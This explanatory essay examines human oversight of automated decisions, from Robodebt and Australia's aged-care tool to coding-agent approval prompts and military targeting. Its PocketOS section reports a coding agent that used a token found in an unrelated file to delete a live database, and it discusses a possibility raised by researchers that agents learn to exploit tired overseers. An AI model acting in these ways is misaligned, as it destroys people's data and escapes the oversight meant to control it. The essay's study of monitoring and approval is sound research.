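In 2020 the government agreed to cancel debts totalling A$1.751 billion, which included refunding A$746 million that about 381,000 people had already paid. The total is slightly more than the A$1.7 billion the whole package was supposed to save. Some of the cancelled debts may have been partly genuine, but nobody could tell which ones because they had been calculated by averaging.

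The Federal Court first approved compensation for Robodebt in 2021, in a settlement of A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigators, which the claimants' lawyers used to reopen the case. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, plus legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered, so the average payment would be A$3,800 if all of them qualify. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027, while people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

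The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also criticised politicians, including Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was established practice. The commission rejected this evidence as "untrue", according to the Goulburn Post.

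The Robodebt royal commission referred six people, including Morrison, to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). On 11 March 2026 the NACC found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed departmental shortcomings for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading.

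Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on these findings. The anti-corruption body did not think it had enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because key admissions from its investigation could not be used in a criminal court. Taxpayers have therefore borne nearly all of the financial cost. Named people designed, approved and defended the rule, and the software did what they had specified, so this unsatisfying result does not come from doubt about who made the decisions.

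### A tool the assessor cannot overrule

Two recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) dealt directly with automation. One asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a subject on which European data protection law already had general rules. Under this framework, people affected should have a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The other proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. The Labor government, which had set up the inquiry after winning the 2022 election, accepted every recommendation at least in principle, according to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*.

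Problems with fixed rules continued. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported on software that cancelled job seekers' income support without considering their circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* describes the fault as a failure to update the system when the law changed. An officer can apply a new law soon after reading it, but software keeps applying the old one until somebody rewrites it.

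Assessors had used the Integrated Assessment Tool since July 2024, but its algorithm began to set home-care funding on 1 November 2025, when the new Support at Home programme started. A trained assessor interviews the older person and enters details such as their mobility and cognition. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. The Australian National Audit Office describes the funding algorithm as rules-based.

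Assessors cannot change either result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* explains that they still help prepare the support plan and can approve some services, but only within the tool's limits. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions describe the assessor's power better than Baum and Laux's causal test, which places the assessor in the loop because the tool produces nothing until somebody enters the answers. Having met the person and seen the home, the assessor may well know that the result is wrong, but has no causal power over it. Robodebt had removed the officer who knew how to check a debt, whereas the aged-care system keeps the expert but no longer lets them make the decision.

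Officials knew of this before the launch. Internal documents from the Department of Health and Aged Care (2026) include an email of 14 October 2025, marked as highly important, with the subject "Dot points on override". Aged Care Guide reports that the department removed an earlier override function without consulting care providers or consumer advocates.

### The case for consistency

The government's reason for the design is consistency. Aged-care funding is limited, and the department says that standard rules share it out more fairly. Two people with the same needs should not get different funding because one of them met a more generous assessor. With a fixed budget, generous decisions also make other people wait longer. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help the system had approved for them, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human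 Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

The aged-care assessment tool guarantees only that the same answers will produce the same result. Assessors still have to judge what to enter, and two may describe the same unsteady walk differently. An assessor who cannot correct a bad result may also be tempted to adjust the answers until the tool gives a better result. This hidden override would be much harder to audit than an open one.

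A consistent tool can also be consistently wrong. According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts assigned scores for how much support a person would need, given the answers in the assessment. The tool combines 11 assessment instruments, which all make some errors. If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people. The other 43% would not all get the wrong funding level, because many of the errors would be too small to change it. The real error rate is unknown because there are no studies of how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need.

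The government's underspending also weakens the budget argument. Rebekha Sharkie, an MP from the small Centre Alliance party, pointed out in Parliament that the government underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The minister attributed this to a lack of capacity among care providers, but the industry's association said providers could have served another 30,000 people.

### What the reviews show

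Requests for review rose nearly sixfold, according to Aged Care Guide, which also gives the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Of the 224 requests that ended in a ruling on the decision itself, 59% succeeded. We cannot apply that rate to everyone the tool has assessed, because people with strong grounds for complaint are more likely to ask for a review. The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret because some people may have got what they needed another way, and others may have given up or become too ill to continue.

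The figures do at least show that a review often changes the outcome. But when correction is left until afterwards, a frail person must first understand that the result might be wrong and then find the energy to contest it, possibly while going without care. An assessor who could fix the result during the original assessment would spare them that. The Inspector-General of Aged Care (2026) told a Senate inquiry that several features of the programme were speeding up older people's decline, including flaws in the tool, long waits and the cost to users.

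### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page investigation of the tool on 26 October 2026 and found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. He concluded that officials had misunderstood important parts of their own legal framework and might still misunderstand them, according to Orange City Life.

Much of the criticism concerns secrecy. Public information did not adequately explain how the answers led to a result, and Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". The tool was opaque because the department had not published enough of its rules, whereas the phrase usually describes learned AI whose workings even its makers cannot follow. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report, and Anderson could not yet say whether outside experts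 could reproduce the algorithm's results. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had not complied with either of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions.

The department defended its preparations by citing 22,000 live trials of the assessment questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The distinction matters because a bad scoring rule can produce wrong results even from good questions, and because the assessors' loss of authority also needed testing.

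The department had also not checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications their work required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. This complicates the case for a human override, because an override depends on the judgment of the person using it.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that the officials who make assessment decisions can replace the tool's result with their own when it is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. He also called for clearer explanations of how to seek a review, stronger audits, and an independent examination of the rules behind the algorithm.

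The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong, so press reports that "many" outcomes were inappropriate rest on complaints. The report is strong evidence that the department could not show its system was fair, but it does not establish whether the tool makes more mistakes than assessors would make without it. That would require a study in which independent clinicians reassessed a random sample of the same people without seeing the tool's results.

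### Putting a person back

The government has moved towards human review but has not agreed to let assessors override the tool. In July 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a new layer of intervention (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). In October the department only "noted" Anderson's main recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent review of the funding and priority rules is due to report in the first half of that year.

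Under the government's plan, an assessor who disagrees with a result refers it to the department. This keeps decisions consistent, since a small central team can apply one standard. But the team could become a bottleneck, as Waymo's remote workers did in the San Francisco power cut, if one flawed rule sends it thousands of similar cases. Much depends on how the department defines "exceptional", because a fault in the scoring could affect many ordinary people.

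The opposition's alternative, the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, would let assessors change a result they consider inaccurate based on their clinical judgment. According to HelloCare (2026), assessment notices would also have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since November 2025 could ask for a new assessment. Aged Care Insite reports that the bill passed the Senate against Labor's votes, then stalled when the government moved to shut down debate. In November a Senate committee also recommended changing the law to allow an override.

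The parties have largely switched positions since Robodebt. The Coalition, which ran that scheme, now sponsors the override bill, while Labor, which ordered the Royal Commission, defends a tool that assessors cannot correct. Parties may find it easier to oppose unsupervised automation when they do not have to balance the budget.

The department could allow overrides and still keep discretion in check by requiring assessors to give written reasons, comparing how often each of them departs from the tool, and investigating the outliers. Records of overrides would also help improve the rules by preserving information that the present design discards. For example, if assessors in different regions kept raising the funding level for people with the same neurological condition, that would be good evidence that the scoring undervalued it.

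The same dispute has reached the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes fears of "robo-planning" there, and Weisenberger's *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health* (2026) criticises the lack of accountability for algorithms in both programmes. A 2026 disability insurance law deals with automated evaluative decisions, which require judgment about a person's situation. A bill on safeguards for automated decisions is still pending.

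Decisions that require judgment need different safeguards from simple calculations. A computer can check whether a form arrived before a deadline, because that question has one right answer. Deciding how much help a person with dementia needs at home requires judgment, so a rule can give consistent answers that are still poor. A properly enforced legal duty to make automated decisions comply with the underlying Act would have stopped Robodebt, but it would not help an older person whose needs the assessment tool misjudged without breaking the law.

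## Coding agents: from approving every action to automatic approval

Developers who use coding agents can refuse each action the agent proposes, unlike the assessors who use Australia's aged-care tool, who cannot change a result even if they know it is wrong. But the developers almost never refuse. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code, so that an automatic check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions.

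Coding agents are learned AI, but the permission settings around them have mostly been fixed rules, such as "always ask before running a command".

### What an approval prompt asks

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why customers cannot log in. The agent might search the code, read an error log, edit two files, install a missing component and run some tests. Under manual approval, the software pauses before an action that could do damage and shows the developer the proposed action. The developer can allow it, refuse it, or approve all actions of that kind from then on.

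The developer has to judge whether the action is safe and whether it belongs to the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and two thirds said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task.

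The approval prompt often gives developers little to judge by, because it shows a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fall into both groups. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, a developer facing an uninformative prompt has causal power but little epistemic access.

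### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised agents in real work before the change. The company measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

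New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Baum and Laux would describe this as a change from "gates", who approve actions before they happen, to "switches", who can stop the agent while it runs.

Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but some of the increase would happen anyway, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer correct the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. Many interruptions also had little to do with danger. In the sample that Anthropic had Claude classify, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.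 Few developers will watch an agent for 45 minutes, though they can easily watch one for 45 seconds.

The agent can also stop itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Relying on the agent to stop has the same weakness as remote assistance for driverless cars, because the agent asks only if it detects that it is uncertain.

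Anthropic argues from these findings that, instead of requiring a person to approve every action, regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Baum and Laux reached a similar one in a different way.

### Approval fatigue

In interviews with Salerno and colleagues, some practitioners described the strain that leads to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. One called reading every request "exhausting", and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, but 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% that they approved by default.

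Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are for routine commands, and a user who read every word would also approve nearly all of them, so the high rate isn't proof that users are inattentive.

A survey that compared how the same people review code and actions gives better evidence. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including reading passwords and running destructive commands. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the code cannot replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code it delivers.

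Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on what volunteers said about themselves, and it cannot show why the groups differed. Still, it gives little support to the idea that warning developers about the risks of agents will make them read approval prompts.

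Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines have changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without careful review.

### An automatic check takes over

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. On 22 October the company announced that most of its Claude apps would also default to auto mode from the following week, extending the change beyond programmers.

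In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions. It allows safe ones and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

For many users this added a safeguard, because a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with the permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or set Claude Code to run shell commands (text instructions that control a computer directly) without asking. The new default could be worse only for users who had been reading their prompts, and they can still choose manual approval.

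### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers it hired through a research vendor. They worked on code and answered permission prompts in an environment built for the study. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

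The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that the check had allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
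| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

At least one of the two safeguards would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). Adding a person who approves every action therefore raises the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

The testers also stopped a smaller share of the commands that the check missed (5.2%) than of those it caught (14.6%). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it. They stopped six, probably because some commands looked harmless to both.

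The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains the smaller part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

### How far the result reaches

Anthropic sells Claude Code and paid for the experiment, so it had a reason to want this result, but a modest bias could not explain a gap this wide. Even developers five times as alert as the testers would have stopped 68% of the commands, well below the share the check stopped.

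The figure of 0.6 points is much less robust, because it depends entirely on the 116 commands that the check missed. The testers were not protecting their own work and may not have known what was valuable in the project. If developers protecting their own code had caught half of those 116, the combined rate would have been 94.5%.

It is doubtful that owners are that much more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems, and so had more at stake, said they approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

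A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's announcement does not give a false-alarm rate for the experiment. It does report that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, contained a block, so the check does not seem to stop work constantly.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

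### Asking people less often

Perhaps people would pay more attention if the software asked them only about the few actions that mattered. Yan (2026) tested this idea, independently of any vendor, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

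| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| AI model asks about the actions it flags | 10 | 53.9% |
| Person sets standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones, and those who saw only flagged actions approved 46.1%. With 78 people in the two groups, the difference is too small to mean much, but it is in the opposite direction from the theory that fewer prompts make people stricter. Standing rules did worse because participants mostly chose "ask me", which returned the decision to them, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw.

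The study is inconclusive because ten prompts in a short session is not rare, and 18 are probably too few to tire anyone. The overreach was also mild, and some participants may have welcomed it. More than 80% of the first two groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Participants did far better than those in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary words, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

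Another limitation of asking only about flagged actions is that the person never sees the dangerous actions that the check misses, so they cannot stop them. They can approve safe actions that it blocked by mistake, but they can also approve dangerous ones. If the check in Anthropic's experiment had referred the 937 commands it blocked to the testers, and they had answered as they did, 800 would have gone ahead. The agent should therefore look for another route before asking the user to overrule the check.

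A person can also approve the agent's whole plan before it starts work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says users sometimes tune out repeated prompts and tend to want a say over the overall strategy. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. They probably think harder about plans, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and someone who rejects one may only want a different design. Approving a plan also does not protect against steps it doesn't mention.

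### The case that agents weaken their overseers

When people catch few dangerous actions, a company can replace them or improve the conditions they work in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue for better conditions. They blame much of the failure on how agents are designed and summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that users have to get a job done while also supervising an agent that produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them. Users cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time they also lose the expertise they need to judge the agent's work, as Bainbridge warned would happen to plant operators.

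Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could worsen this problem. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signs of users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make it even easier to approve the next action without thinking. An agent could learn to exploit its overseers' inattention without anyone intending it.

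The early steps of this argument fit the surveys well. In Wu and colleagues' sample, half the developers both said agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The evidence for lasting harm is weaker, since much of it comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility.

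They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. The difference is real, but it only shows that adapting will be harder. Users who turn off the prompts and interrupt more often have already adapted in one way, although Anthropic's data cannot show whether this makes them safer.

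Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for the developers of agents and the organisations that deploy them. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, require explicit verification before a consequential step, and group related actions so that users review them together. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have staff regularly do some of the work without AI. They could also prevent anyone who benefits from an output's approval from being the one to approve it.

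They also propose planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them, and giving those who don't a break or retraining. Anthropic's experiment did much the same with its testers, and its results suggest how much a break could help. If rest had fully restored the testers' attention, they would have gone from stopping 5% of dangerous commands back to about 17%, which is still a poor safeguard.

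Better review screens have also had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the review screen of a web-browsing agent to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new screen, but they were not meaningfully better at judging whether the agent's answer was correct. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the added confidence is worrying because it could discourage users from checking further.

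The remedies that depend least on the overseer's attention look more promising. For example, Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting what the agent may do without approval and having machines verify whatever does not require judgment. Auto mode overlaps with these ideas, but Mitchell and colleagues want automatic checks to supplement human review, while Anthropic mostly uses an automatic check to replace it.

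Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, also want the builders and deployers of agents to share the burden of oversight instead of leaving it to the individual user. They conclude from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that an overseer needs to know the system's abilities and limits, observe its actions, control its behaviour and intervene in time. The first three resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. Intervening in time is harder with agents, because they can do serious damage before a person finishes reading what they are doing.

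### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held both the live data and the backups PocketOS relied on, and deleting it took nine seconds.

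The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only the test environment would be affected. This "confession" attracted much of the attention, but a language model's later account of its reasons may not describe what caused the action. The agent's written instructions had also warned against destructive commands that nobody had requested, but nothing enforced those instructions.

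Neither Crane nor Railway describes anyone approving the command. An approval prompt might have helped, because the command contained the word "volumeDelete" and many developers are wary of deletions. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a developer who thought the volume belonged to the test environment could have read the prompt carefully and still approved the command. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on, but this task was not supposed to touch a live system.

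Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent directly by software took effect immediately. Crane says PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete data. He blames Railway for not offering tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer them, but admits that its process made it easiest to create a token with more access than the work required. By both accounts, the agent had far more access than its task needed, contrary to the principle of least privilege that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

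Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software. The delay works even if nobody is alert during the nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, too late to prevent it but soon enough to have undone it under the new rule.

A delay works for deleted data but not for data an agent has sent to outsiders, because nobody can make a published customer list secret again. Anthropic's check is therefore meant never to approve sending code or secrets outside the user's environment. To send them, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

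## Military targeting: human approval at high volume

Railway's 48-hour delay works because a company can restore deleted data. Nobody can undo a missile strike, so any check has to come before the launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries, which used fixed rules to classify what their radar detected, shot down two friendly aircraft even though people operated each battery. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven, which combines learned AI with ordinary databases, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American missiles hit a primary school that day.

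### Patriot batteries in Iraq

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. A psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s describes its two modes in a report for the think tank CNAS (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order the launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March 2003 a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the operators believed it was attacking them. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile.

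The operators who fired on the Tornado had few ways to check the label. Their main safeguard was "identification friend or foe", in which a radio signal prompts an aircraft to send back a code. The encrypted version performed very poorly throughout the war and in many earlier training exercises, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery, as Energy Daily reports from the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The operators also couldn't easily ask anyone else, because vital parts of their communications equipment were still on the way to the Gulf, FlightGlobal reports. They had causal power, since they could hold their fire, but almost no epistemic access.

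The British inquiry found that they also had only about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had somewhat longer against a ballistic missile. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another, and a crew would lose part of that time before the radar detected the missile. According to the slides, crews leaned towards firing because a missed missile might kill thousands of people, and a mistaken launch fewer than ten.

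The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software and that the operating procedure was "largely automatic". This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. They mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or about one in every 20,000 flights. Because there were only nine real missiles to fire at, those two mistakes made up 18% of all engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate classifier can produce an alarming share of wrong targets.

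According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of skill loss two decades earlier.

After the second shootdown, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. More control alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had itself decided to fire. The board's other proposals, a working identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft, would have given operators better reasons to hold fire.

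### From raw data to a proposed target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting far more images than its analysts could look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. The data company Palantir is the main contractor for the Maven Smart System, the software that military staff now use.

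Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and existing intelligence records on one map. It drew on 179 sources in 2024 at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Machine-learning models search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst is supposed to confirm or reject the label. Known sites, such as naval bases, can also come from military records rather than from a model.

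The software then helps staff decide what to attack and with what. It compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and a user can choose one and order the attack from the same screen. Large language models let staff ask questions about the data in ordinary language. So far, staff have used Anthropic's Claude for this. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

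Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally all had a part in the targeting process, which the military calls the "kill chain", so people can reject a target at several points. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which would mean that Maven has a human in the loop.

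CSIS argues that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgment. Its most striking evidence is an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, which found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. This is good evidence that a small team can do the work, but weaker evidence about judgment in a real war, where a team of 20 also has fewer people who might notice that a record is wrong.

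### Eighty-six seconds per target

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Critics have concluded that human approval is becoming a rubber stamp, as Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports. But 86 seconds is the interval between targets, and it equals the review time only if one person reviews them all, one after another. With several people working in parallel:

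minutes per check = (1,440 × reviewers on duty) / (targets per day × checks per target)

The 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. For 1,000 targets, the formula gives:

| Reviewers on duty at any moment | One check per target | Four separate checks per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 36 minutes |

The 20 in the table is the size of the team in the exercises, which may differ greatly from the number at Centcom. Judging whether Centcom's review was adequate requires knowing how many people did it, how many checks each target received, and who had to see every target. If a single commander signed off all 1,000 within the day, they had an average of 86 seconds for each, however many analysts worked below them. Such a signature could still be reasonable if it only confirmed that others had finished their checks.

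The review could also have started before the war, since planners can examine a naval base weeks before they attack it. That would spread the work over many more hours. But officials told Bloomberg that an order in the last days of February for an overwhelming attack had left less time to finalise targets. Targets reviewed in advance also run out as a war continues. The military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes.

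### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and other counts are higher. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The school also had its own website.

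Most of the public account of the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). They said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but had logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the old record into Maven with other potential targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

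The officials also said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

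The Pentagon told Bloomberg that the Minab strike was still under investigation, and by 23 October it had not published its findings or said when it would, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said that day that he believed a person had made the final call, but this was his own assessment. The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

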